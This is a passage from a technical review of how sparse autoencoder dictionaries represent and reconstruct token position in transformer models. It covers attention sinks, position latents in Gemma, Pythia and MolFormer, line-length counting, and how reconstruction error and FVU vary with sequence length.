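Attention to the first token can change for much longer, however. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token when they have nothing useful to collect, a pattern called an attention sink. If the first token's score exceeds every other token's by *s*, its weight is

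$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+p-1}.$$

With $e^s = 1000$, the weight is 89% at position 128, 49% at position 1,024 and 11% at position 8,192, so the share going to all other tokens rises from 11% to 89%. A head like this would write much more content into the residual stream late in a long text than it did anywhere in a dictionary's training data. Real heads can adjust their scores, so these numbers only show that the effect could be large.

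Middle-layer activations in rotary models do contain information about token position. Delisle and Tan fitted a linear regression from the residual stream to the logarithm of token position and tested it on separate articles. It explained 92% to 97% of the variance in seven rotary models from the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, compared with 99% in GPT-2. Their passages were at most 128 tokens long, so we can't infer from this result how the signal behaves at position 5,000.

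Part of that signal may just mark the first token, which often has an enormous activation. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction of greatest variance, where such activations lie, the score fell from 95% to 74% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 68% in Gemma-2-9B, but barely changed in Pythia-1.4B.

### Where vision transformers keep position

A linear regression can find position information in both kinds of model, but it doesn't show how that information got there. Mannes and colleagues looked for the source by intervening on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as tokens. They compared four models with learned absolute embeddings to four with rotary encoding, using images divided into a 14 × 14 grid of patches. In the rotary models, half of the planes in each head rotate according to a patch's row and half according to its column.

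The dictionaries for the models with absolute position encoding each contained 18 to 24 latents, out of 3,840, that responded to a patch's row or column regardless of the image's content. Zeroing the 20 such latents in the main model's dictionary cut a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the exact patch from 99.7% to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random latents left it at 99.1%. Later layers did not restore the lost position information. Some of the position signal was also in the reconstruction error, because when Mannes and colleagues added that error back, the probe's accuracy recovered to between 57% and 93% across the four models.

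The study found no comparable latents in the two rotary models it screened. This is weak evidence on its own, because the SAEs worked badly on these models and the dictionaries could have missed such latents. The study measured spatial structure as the correlation between how close two patches are and how similar their activations are. Replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised this correlation by up to 0.21 in one rotary model, compared with about 0.06 in two models with absolute position encoding.

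The rotations can be edited without using the SAE. When all of them were turned off, probes for row and column fell to chance. When they were turned off only in the first six layers, the later layers rebuilt 50% to 71% of the lost spatial structure. So the absolute models receive position once and carry it forward, while the rotary models compute it repeatedly inside attention. Differences in training could explain some of this contrast, but it also appeared between an absolute and a rotary model that shared a training recipe and reached the same accuracy, 84.6%. Spatial structure at the input was strong in the absolute model (0.57) and almost absent in the rotary one (0.03).

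Rotary encoding supplies only the offsets between patches, so a model needs a fixed reference point to work out absolute position. In these models, that point is the edge of the image. A third of the way through the network, probes identified a patch's row or column 95% to 100% of the time at the border, but only 14% to 56% of the time in the center.

The closest equivalent in a text is its beginning. If language models behave similarly, they should encode position precisely over the first tokens and only vaguely thousands of tokens later, which would leave little new position signal that a dictionary could reconstruct badly. But the analogy is loose, because vision transformers have no causal mask. Some dictionaries for Gemma, a rotary language model, also do contain latents that track position. Mannes and colleagues used a single image size for their dictionaries, so they did not test any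 dictionary beyond its training length.

### Marks's Pythia dictionary

The earliest evidence on length came from the exchange that exposed the GPT-2 problem. Marks had trained a dictionary for Pythia-70M on sequences of up to 128 tokens. He plotted its performance by position, as for Bloom's dictionary, and found no break after 128. The Pythia dictionary was for layer 1, which is a good comparison because GPT-2's early layers were affected most.

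Marks guessed that rotary encoding or the training data might explain the difference. Marks had used sequences of varying length and left-padded the short ones to 128 tokens, whereas Bloom used contexts of 128 tokens.

The padding is unlikely to be the reason. In GPT-2, left padding could only move a short text to later positions within the first 128, so it would not have supplied any of the missing position vectors. In Pythia, moving a text has no effect as long as attention ignores the padding. Mixing in shorter sequences means the dictionary is trained on fewer long contexts, so if it has any effect, it should make a break more likely.

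One commenter found Marks's result unsurprising, arguing that rotary encoding was designed partly to help models handle longer sequences. That argument applies to a language model running past its own training range. EleutherAI trained Pythia on 2,048-token sequences, so position 500 was within the model's training range and outside only the dictionary's. The absence of position vectors is a better explanation.

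Still, Marks's evidence is one plot of one dictionary for a six-layer model. Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small differ in size and training text as well as position encoding, and the two researchers trained their dictionaries with separate code. The result shows that not every dictionary trained on short text starts failing at its training length, but it doesn't establish how well rotary dictionaries in general work on longer text.

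### Why FVU can mislead when length changes

Delisle and Tan tested a released Pythia-160M dictionary and found that total FVU rose fivefold on longer sequences. This at first seems like evidence against Marks's result, but their figures also show the effect of leaving out first tokens and separators.

| Sequence length | Tokens included | Number of tokens | Variance along main direction | Total FVU | FVU outside main direction | Ratio |
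|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 100,000 | 87.6% | 0.024 | 0.194 | 8.1 |
| 128 | All but first | 99,211 | 80.0% | 0.040 | 0.203 | 5.0 |
| 512 | All | 100,000 | 66.6% | 0.063 | 0.189 | 3.0 |
| 512 | All but first | 99,795 | 55.0% | 0.086 | 0.191 | 2.2 |
| 2,049 | All | 100,000 | 33.0% | 0.119 | 0.178 | 1.5 |
| 2,049 | All but separators | 99,978 | 31.6% | 0.122 | 0.178 | 1.5 |

The main direction is the first principal component, the single direction along which activations vary most. With *w* as its share of the variance, the exact split is

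$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{main} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{outside}.$$

The first term is close to zero, so the ratio in the last column is about 1/(1 − *w*).

If we set the variance outside the main direction to 1 in each row that includes all tokens, the total variance in the denominator falls by about 82%, from 8.1 at 128 tokens to 3.0 at 512 and 1.5 at 2,049. Over the same range, the error falls by only 8%.

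The variance along the main direction, on the same scale, is 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49. It is almost exactly inversely proportional to sequence length, as expected if each sequence has about the same number of huge activations regardless of length. At 128 tokens, over half of that variance remains after excluding the first token, so the huge activations are not all there.

Large activations can also hide real damage. Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B have a total FVU of 0.00037 and an FVU of 0.33 outside the main direction. If the second figure doubled on long text and *w* stayed the same, the reported variance explained would fall only from 99.96% to 99.93%, which few people would notice.

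The problem looks different for dictionaries whose training data excluded the large activations. One Qwen-Scope dictionary has a total FVU of 1.02 on 128-token text, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Removing 0.8% of the tokens, or about one per sequence, lowers the FVU to 0.24. An effect of length on the other 99.2% could easily go unnoticed in the total FVU.

The Pythia-160M dictionary's slight improvement outside the main direction would be unsurprising if the dictionary was trained on long text. Delisle and Tan do not give the training length, so the table does not test whether the dictionary fails beyond it. But the table makes a GPT-2-style collapse in the first few hundred positions very unlikely, because a sharp rise in error after position 128 would have affected 94% of the tokens in the longest sequences.

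The conditions differ in text format as well as length. The 128-token and 512-token rows use separate chunks with no start marker, while the 2,049-token rows use texts joined by end-of-sequence separators. Leaving the 22 separators out of the average changes little, but later tokens could still attend to them. Such markers can have a large effect, as in Llama-3.1-8B, where excluding the first token cuts the main direction's share of variance from 97% to 3% if the text begins with a start marker, but only from 98% to 91% if it doesn't.

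### A direct test on Llama

The test by He and colleagues is more informative because the training length is known. They trained 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B on documents cut off at 1,024 tokens and did not pack documents together, so no token in the training data had more than about a thousand tokens before it.

For the test, He and colleagues took every document of more than 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a benchmark for long-context models, and cut it to 8,192. This gave 166 documents and 1.3 million tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens of each document, the mean squared reconstruction error was 0.0086, compared with an implied value of about 0.0077 on the training data. L0 rose from 50 to 55, which was possible because they replace the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training.

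As in GPT-2, more latents are active and reconstruction is worse, but the change here is small. Shrinking variance can't explain the 12% rise in mean squared error, because that metric isn't divided by variance.

Some of the rise may not come from length, because He and colleagues compare long benchmark documents with the training data rather than with the first 1,024 tokens of the same documents. A change of text can easily shift L0 by more than five. On 128-token WikiText passages, Delisle and Tan counted only 29 to 35 active latents per token in six of these dictionaries. That text was both different and shorter, so their result can't separate the two causes either, but it shows that a rise from 50 to 55 is weak evidence of a length effect. The change of text could also have hidden a larger effect of length.

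He and colleagues say that the degradation "converges at around 8192 tokens". A leveling-off would fit with averages that settle down as the text grows. But their data also stop at 8,192 tokens, so it is hard to be confident about what happens beyond that length. They measured error and L0 on the long documents but not delta loss, the measure that first revealed GPT-2's failure. The 12% figure is also a single average, whereas in GPT-2 the damage varied greatly from layer to layer.

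The result is reassuring for texts of several thousand tokens, but it is weaker evidence for the very long inputs that Llama 3.1 accepts. Meta first trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens and then extended its range to about 128,000, and the test did not go beyond the original length.

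## Which latents encode token position, and what do they measure?

Dictionaries for several language models contain latents that track how far a token is from the start of the text, paragraph, sentence or line. The distance from the start of the text keeps growing as the text gets longer, but the other distances reset at each boundary, so a longer text mostly repeats their values from the dictionary's training data. The most detailed catalog of these latents covers only Gemma 2 2B and relies mainly on correlations, which can't always show whether a latent tracks a position or the kind of text that tends to appear there.

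### Position neurons

Before SAEs became common, researchers had found single neurons that track position, where a neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of a model's MLP. Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of models with learned absolute position embeddings. They ran the models on 2,048-token stretches of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and recorded how often each neuron was active at each position. If $r_p$ is that frequency at position *p*, *r* is the neuron's overall frequency and *T* is the number of positions, the mutual information between activity and position is

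$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r} + (1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right].$$

The score is zero for a neuron that is equally active at every position. The paper kept neurons that scored above 0.05, which is a fairly low threshold. With natural logarithms, a neuron active on 66% of tokens in the first half of a text and 34% in the second half would pass. The evidence is more convincing for the clearest of these neurons, which had the same pattern in all three kinds of text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons were active over different ranges that together covered every position.

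*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applies the same procedure to GPT-2 medium and finds similar neurons, mostly in layers 0 to 2. Voita and colleagues also trained a small model with no position encoding. It still developed position neurons, but only broad ones, such as neurons active before or after a certain point.

In GPT-2 small, SAE latent activations also vary with position well beyond layer 0. Their average rises and falls about twice over the 1,024 positions in most layers, and about four times in layers 1 to 3. Zeroing or shuffling the position embeddings removes the pattern. But these SAEs were trained on sequences much shorter than 1,024 tokens, so part of the pattern could come from the false activations described earlier.

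### Dense latents in Gemma 2

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for position latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They considered only dense latents, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, and researchers had suspected they were a by-product of SAE training.

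For each dense latent, they ran the model on 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens and projected every residual stream vector onto the latent's decoder direction. They then correlated this projection with the token's distance from the last period, the last newline and the start of the input. The first two stand in for the start of the sentence and paragraph. They used Spearman's ρ, which compares ranks instead of raw values. It is 1 if the projection always rises with distance and −1 if it always falls. A latent counted as a position latent if ρ was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

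A correlation of 0.4 is modest, since distance then accounts for only 16% of the variance in the ranks. But plots of ρ for all the dense latents show clear groups of outliers, so the classification doesn't depend entirely on the cutoff.

| Distance measured from | Where in Gemma 2 2B | Example in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of sentence | Mostly before layer 10 | Latent 4341 |
| Start of paragraph | Mostly before layer 10 | Latent 8680 |
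| Start of context | Throughout the model | Latent 697 |

The sentence and paragraph latents are hard to tell apart because newlines usually follow periods, and sentence position and paragraph position rise together. Sun and colleagues add that sparsity pressure is weak on latents that are active so often. An SAE can therefore learn two latents that each mix the two positions, instead of one latent for each position, and reconstruct the activations just as well.

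They used projections because they expected the direction itself to carry position information, even where the latent's value is below its threshold. Their results therefore describe directions, and a latent can pass the test even if it is inactive over much of the range it supposedly tracks.

Inactivity over part of the range is normal because most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents that point in nearly opposite directions. For latent *i*, with encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the study defines the score

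$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\ \cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j).$$

If both cosines are close to −1, the score is close to 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked and found none. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B show the same tendency.

An SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's value can't be negative. Suppose the activation's component along some direction, after subtracting the decoder bias, runs from −6 at the first token to +6 at the thousandth. One latent can represent only the positive half, so a second latent pointing the opposite way has to represent the negative half. A researcher browsing the dictionary would find one latent active early in a text and another active late, and might explain them separately,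 although they describe a single quantity.

### Do dense latents come from the model?

Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training produces dense latents regardless of its input. They took an SAE for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and set that part of every activation to zero. A new SAE trained on the edited activations had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had many dense ones. The results held for dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If training produced dense latents regardless of its input, new ones should have appeared in the directions that remained after the dense subspace was removed.

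This is good evidence that dense latents in general reflect something in the model, but the control matched only the number of latents, not the share of variance they account for, which is probably larger for dense latents. The test also treated all dense latents together, in a layer where many of them seem to have roles other than tracking position. In Gemma Scope's dictionary for that layer, about 40% of the dense latents have encoder directions that partly overlap with ten directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, and about 20% promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. A linear regression can recover position from the residual stream without an SAE, as described earlier, which is more direct evidence that the model contains position information.

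*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study, found that changing an SAE's random seed changes the individual dense latents but leaves the subspace they span much the same. Ordinary latents also vary. Two dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small that differ only in their seed share about 55% of their latents, judging by decoder directions, and dictionaries trained on different corpora share between 6% and 29%. These figures aren't specific to position latents, which might be more stable because texts in every corpus have a beginning. They are still a reason to search a whole dictionary for position information rather than rely on a latent's index from an earlier release.

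### Telling position from content

A latent for introductions is active near the start of most articles, and a latent for closing remarks is active near the end. Both would correlate with position even if the model kept no count of tokens. To distinguish such latents from ones that encode position, an experimenter can move the same passage to different positions and test different passages at the same position.

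This example uses two passages. "In this article, we examine three causes of the strike" is an introductory sentence, and "The beam then passes through a second lens" comes from the middle of a physics text. Here are made-up activations for two latents, with each passage placed at about positions 20 and 620.

| Latent | Introduction at 20 | Introduction at 620 | Physics at 20 | Physics at 620 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
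| Position latent | 4.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Introduction latent | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Ordinary articles supply mostly the first and last columns, in which the two latents look almost identical. The two middle columns show the difference. To put a number on it, write *f(p, t)* for the activation on passage *t* at position *p*, and take the share of its variance that position alone explains:

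$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_p\big(\operatorname{mean}_t f(p,t)\big)}{\operatorname{Var}_{p,t}\, f(p,t)}.$$

The share is 99.9% for the position latent and 0.3% for the introduction latent. Real latents may well fall in between. For example, a model could represent "this is an introduction" more strongly when the sentence is at the start of a document.

In a model with rotary position encoding, changing the position index alone has no effect, so moving a passage requires putting other text in front of it. The content of that text may influence the latent, so the experimenter should average over several unrelated prefixes. The choice of prefix can also show which starting point a latent measures from. Adding a paragraph before the passage increases the passage's distance from the start of the context but not from the start of its own paragraph. In the first sentence of a text, these distances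 are the same.

In their one test of this kind, Sun and colleagues inserted formatting newlines into a text and found that the paragraph latent in layer 5 did not respond to them. The latent therefore seems to track real paragraph breaks, and distance from the last newline is only a rough proxy for them. Their sentence latent is more doubtful because it activates especially strongly on topic sentences, which suggests that content has some influence. They based the rest of their classification on correlations in ordinary text, so some of their start-of-context latents might partly track what documents tend to open with.

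A chemical language model allows a stronger test, because SMILES notation spells out a molecule atom by atom, and starting from a different atom gives a different string for the same molecule. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, trained SAEs on five layers of MolFormer, which uses rotary encoding. They called a latent a position latent if the average correlation between its activation and a token's place in the string was at least 0.6 in absolute value. These latents were common in early layers and rarer in later ones. MolFormer has no causal mask, so rotary models can develop position latents without one, although the search in rotary vision transformers described earlier found none.

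Rewriting a molecule as a different SMILES string disturbed the SAE's code more than corrupting the string into invalid SMILES did, probably because the corrupted strings keep most of their tokens in order. Most of the latents with large shifts were position latents in the early layers, but not from layer 6 on, which suggested that the disturbance spreads from position latents to others. To test this, Kenneth and colleagues took 21,545 pairs of strings with equal numbers of tokens and replaced the position latents' activations on the rewritten string with those from the standard string. Patching layers 1 and 3 sharply reduced the number of other latents with large shifts in layers 9 and 12. When they also patched layer 6, only one such latent remained in layer 9 and none in layer 12. Patching layer 1 alone, however, increased the number of shifted latents in layer 3.

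So these latents affect what the model computes later, but many combine position with content. One is active on carbon atoms and gets stronger toward the end of the string, and another responds to closing brackets and gets weaker. A third latent's activation drops when the first atom changes from carbon to nitrogen. The patch may therefore have restored some information about which atom was where, as well as position itself.

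### Counting characters in a line

A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to track how many characters are already on the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose that had no line breaks at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Wrapping puts words at more or less accidental places in the line, so this design separates position from content well.

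Their dictionary was a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but reconstructs activations in several layers at once. Ten of its latents track the number of characters since the last newline. Each is active over one range of counts, and neighboring ranges overlap. At one point in their example prompt, a latent for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 are active together. The ranges get wider as the count increases, so the model's estimate is coarser toward the end of a long line.

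Each of these latents covers part of a curve. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. To store 150 values along a straight line, the model would have to crowd neighboring counts together or use enormous vectors for the largest ones. Yet a linear regression on the same kind of activations predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. High linear predictability, like that reported earlier for token position, therefore does not establish that a model stores a quantity along a single direction.

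The model uses the curve. Removing the subspace containing the curve raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a newline. In a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, replacing the six-dimensional component representing the character count with the average component for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Attention produces the count by a calculation like the earlier one for the sink, but with the last newline in place of the first token. A counting head attends to the newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Different heads switch at different distances. Each writes along roughly one direction, and their sum traces the curve. Five heads in the first layer are enough to predict the count with an R² of 0.93. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* trains a small model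 on the same task and finds that the curve forms abruptly during training, just as the model starts to predict line breaks accurately.

Similar latents exist in public dictionaries. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wraps 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and ranks latents by how much their average activation varies with position in the line. One of the highest-ranked latents in Llama-3.1-8B peaks near character 62, and one in Gemma-2-9B peaks near character 69. The peaks of the top 20 latents span almost the whole line. Automatically generated labels often don't mention this behavior, so searching them for words like "position" would miss many of these latents. Because the study uses only one line width, a latent that peaks at character 140 might equally be tracking the ten characters left in the line.

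Position in the line and position in the text are separate quantities for a model, and GPT-2 is the clearest example. Its residual stream encodes token position almost perfectly, but a linear regression for position in the line reaches an R² of only 0.36, compared with 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B. GPT-2 models also predict line breaks in wrapped text correctly less than 20% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for Gemma 2 models. T-Tech attributes such differences mainly to training data.

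The catalog for Gemma 2 2B would miss hill-shaped latents. If a latent's activation rises steadily to the middle of a text and falls steadily afterwards, its Spearman correlation with position is zero, even if its activation depends entirely on position. A latent for a narrow range, such as tokens 300 to 350, would also fail the density requirement, since it would be active on only 5% of tokens in a 1,024-token context. The Gemma 2 search could therefore find latents whose activation steadily rises or falls with position, but not a chain of narrow latents like the one for characters.

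This matters for tokens past the training length. If position lies along one direction, a latent can describe a later token by taking a larger value than it did in training. If position instead follows a curve covered by a series of latents, each active over a narrow range, no latent covers positions beyond the last range unless the curve has almost stopped moving by then. We don't know which of these better describes how rotary models represent distance from the start of the text, because the contexts in the Gemma 2 study ended at 1,024 tokens and the character counts ended at 150.

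### Where does position go when training penalizes dense latents?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to get rid of dense latents because interpretability scores, which usually average over randomly chosen latents, hide those that are hard to interpret but frequently active. A hundred dense latents make up only 0.6% of a dictionary with 16,384 entries. But if each is active on 20% of tokens, an average of 20 are active per token, which is a fifth of all active latents when L0 is 100.

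Gemma Scope 2 therefore has two sparsity penalties. The main one keeps the number of active latents per token close to a target but does not limit how often any one latent is active. The second penalizes latents that are active on a large share of the tokens in each training batch. With an aggressive version of the second penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

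The penalty changes the dictionary but not the language model, so Gemma 3's activations still contain whatever position information they had before. T-Tech predicted position in the line from Gemma-3-4B's activations with an R² of 0.49, but did not examine a dictionary for that model. McDougall and colleagues do not examine position latents, and nobody else seems to have checked what happened to them in Gemma Scope 2.

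In an antipodal pair for position, each latent might normally be active on about half of all tokens. The sparsity penalty could raise their thresholds until only the most extreme positions activate them, so that position in the middle of the text becomes part of the reconstruction error. It could also replace the pair with a series of latents that each cover a narrow range of positions. Covering every position would then take at least ten latents if one is active at a time, or twenty if two are. Or the position signal could be spread across content latents, so that a latent for introductions, for example, also added part of the "early in the text" signal to the reconstruction. That would be the most misleading outcome for anyone interpreting the latents, because no label would mention position.

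A reader raised a similar worry about *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the 2025 post that introduced the penalty. The reader argued that frequent latents might be the basis directions of a subspace that the model uses all the time, and that splitting them could move the dictionary further from the model's own features even as interpretability scores improved. One of the researchers replied that it was "pretty plausible that something pathological like that is happening", and that they had released the method as an interesting idea without being confident that it was better. Sun and colleagues' results strengthen the worry, but they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied, and some of the rest may be noise that should be removed.

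Whether a latent passes the 10% limit also depends on the length of the sequences used to measure its activity. A latent that is active on every token after position 930 is active on 9% of tokens in a 1,024-token sequence, so it passes. If it stayed active to the end of a 128,000-token text, it would be active on 99% of tokens.

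## How does reconstruction error change with position within the training length?

In the GPT-2 and Gemma 2 SAEs tested, reconstruction error is very low for the first few tokens and then rises quickly. In Gemma 2, it mostly levels off later. Position therefore affects error even where the SAE had plenty of training data. The leading explanation is that later activations carry more information from the preceding text, so the same number of latents reconstructs them less accurately. The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect.

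### Measuring error at each position

The reconstruction error at position *p* is an average over texts:

$$E(p) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x_p-\hat{x}_p\|^2.$$

To turn this into an FVU, an experimenter has to choose a variance to divide by. One choice is the variance at that position, and another is the variance over all *L* positions together:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{own}(p) = \frac{E(p)}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x_p-\bar{x}_p\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU}_{all}(p) = \frac{E(p)}{V}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{q=1}^{L}\mathbb{E}\,\|x_q-\bar{x}\|^2.$$

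Here $\bar{x}_p$ is the mean activation at position *p* and $\bar{x}$ is the mean over all positions. These made-up numbers show how much the choice can matter. The overall variance is 50 because most positions are late.

| Position | Squared error | Variance at that position | Error / own variance | Error / overall variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 6 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
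| 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Reconstruction error quadruples over the length of the text when divided by the overall variance, but falls by a third when divided by the variance at each position. Both results are correct, because the first measures how much error the dictionary adds at each position and the second measures the share of the variation there that the dictionary misses. A paper that plots only one of them should also plot the variance at each position.

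The position's own variance also excludes whatever all texts share at that position. At GPT-2's input, for example, the position vector is part of the mean $\bar{x}_p$, so it adds nothing to the denominator. A dictionary that fails to reconstruct the position vector can have an own-variance FVU above 1 even if it reconstructs every word perfectly.

The overall-variance version has one convenient property, which is that its average over positions is exactly the ordinary FVU. That average can hide a lot. Suppose a dictionary has an FVU of 0.10 on the first 128 positions and 0.60 on the next 896, with equal variance at each position. Over 1,024 tokens, its FVU is

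$$\frac{128\times 0.10 + 896\times 0.60}{1024} = 0.54.$$

The FVU is 0.10 on 128-token texts and 0.35 on 256-token texts. The figure of 0.54 does not match the error at any position, and it does not show a sudden change at 128. If the early positions had ten times the variance of the later ones, the FVU over 1,024 tokens would be only 0.31, so very large activations can also distort this measure.

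The average would also barely register a doubling of the error on the first ten tokens, which make up about 1% of the data.

### Gemma Scope's curves

Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction error by position for Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with about 131,000 latents trained separately on the middle layer's residual stream, attention head output and MLP output. They excluded special tokens such as the start marker, so the huge activations that often occur there do not affect the curves. The curves probably stay within the training length, because the evaluation texts were 1,024 tokens long and Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens for one of the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries in the same release.

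All three kinds of dictionary start with an error close to zero, which rises rapidly over the first few tokens. After that they differ.

| Activations | Error after the initial rise |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is almost flat after 100 tokens |
| MLP output | Peaks at about the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

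Other layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings gave similar curves, as did the other Gemma 2 models.

Error starts low because the causal mask makes the activation at the first token after the start marker depend only on that token and the marker. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so this position has at most that many possible activations, and each contains only what a single token suggests. By the tenth token, the number of possible texts is vastly larger.

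Lieberum and colleagues speculate that the later differences arise because attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs do mostly local work, such as recognizing short phrases, that needs only a few preceding tokens. This fits the early peak for MLPs but fits the attention curve less well, because long-range attention should keep collecting new information well after token 100. It may do so without the extra information being any harder to reconstruct.

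These curves show squared error without dividing it by the variance at each position, so part of the initial rise could come from activations varying less at the start of a text. The curves don't show whether the dictionaries miss a larger share of the variance at later positions.

Lieberum and colleagues also measured delta loss by position. The results were too noisy for a firm conclusion, though delta loss seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, especially in the residual stream. The noise is unsurprising because 2,048 evaluation sequences provide only 2,048 tokens at each position, and next-token loss varies greatly from token to token. Averaging over blocks of neighboring positions would reduce the noise.

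Delta loss by position is also harder to interpret. When reconstructions replace the activations throughout a text, a late token attends to hundreds of earlier tokens whose reconstructions all contain errors, so its delta loss reflects those errors as well as its own.

### The first token in GPT-2

Gao and colleagues found a similar trend in GPT-2 small, where tokens at later positions are harder to reconstruct. They suggest that the residual stream contains more features later in the text. Their training length was only 64 tokens, so the error rises even over short distances.

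The first token is an exception because its activation is so large that its normalized error is extremely low. In most of GPT-2's layers, its activation is more than ten times as long as the activations at other positions, so an error of 1% of its squared length would be at least as large as the entire squared length of an ordinary token's activation.

When Gao and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions in these layers, next-token loss rose significantly more at the first position than elsewhere. They attribute this to a huge component of the first token's activation that is used mainly by attention from later tokens and does little for the prediction at the first position. That prediction depends on the much smaller remainder, so an SAE can reconstruct 99% of the activation and still lose most of what matters for predicting the next token.

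### Errors of equal size can have different effects

The same amount of reconstruction error may do more damage at some positions than at others. One way to check this is to replace an activation with the SAE's reconstruction, then with a random vector at the same distance from the original, and measure how much GPT-2's predicted probabilities change each time. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged.

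In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated an earlier comparison of SAE errors with random errors. They used Bloom's dictionaries and texts of 128 tokens, the length on which Bloom had trained the dictionaries. In the earlier comparison, SAE errors in the residual stream changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors did. The size of this gap depended somewhat on position. The gap remained when the experimenter replaced the activation of a single token, at position 32, so errors building up along the text are not its only cause.

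The SAE's errors still had a larger effect in the new experiments, but Lee and Heimersheim argue that the random errors were a poor baseline. Those errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 is more sensitive to changes in the directions that real activations use. They therefore drew two random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between them as the random error. In layer 6, these errors changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. The effects were generally closer in other layers too, though with considerable variation.

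This weakens the case that SAE errors are unusually harmful, but it does not settle the question about position, because Lee and Heimersheim averaged over all positions. If activations vary in different directions early and late in a text, a fair baseline needs the covariance at each position. With that baseline, the dependence on position might disappear, or the SAE might turn out to lose more important information at some positions than at others.

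### Do later activations use more directions?

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B change along a text. For each position, they took activations from many different texts, scaled them to length 1 and calculated an effective number of dimensions:

$$d(p) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\,[(u\cdot u')^2]},$$

where *u* and *u′* are the scaled activations at position *p* in two different texts. If activations are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, the average squared dot product is 0.01 and *d* is 100. If they all point the same way, *d* is 1.

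The effective dimension rose steadily with position. As a control, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations within each text, which keeps the vectors but removes their order. The effective dimension then stayed nearly constant, so the growth depends on where the activations occur in the text.

They conclude that later activations contain more concepts and take more latents to describe. The first claim is plausible, but their measure, effective dimension, does not directly count the concepts in a single activation. For example, two sets of texts could have activations built from the same 100 perpendicular directions. In the first set, each activation uses exactly one direction, chosen at random. In the second, each activation is an equal mixture of ten, with random signs. The effective dimension is 100 in both cases, but an SAE needs one latent per token for the first set and ten for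 the second.

A shared component can also keep the effective dimension low. Suppose half of each activation's squared length lies along a direction shared by all texts, and the rest is spread evenly over 200 other directions. The effective dimension is then about 4. If the shared portion falls to 30%, the effective dimension rises to about 11, although the same 200 directions are in use. Early activations might well have a larger shared component, since there is less text to make them differ. Some of the measured growth could therefore come from the shared component shrinking, which would not require extra latents.

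### How much of an activation comes from the context?

Lubana and colleagues also found that with 500 tokens of context, up to 80% of an activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the preceding activations in the same text.

The calculation uses the current activation to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so it is not quite a prediction from context. Some overlap is also automatic, since a random 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would contain about 22% of an arbitrary vector's squared length. The 80% figure is far above that, so activations in the same text have a lot in common.

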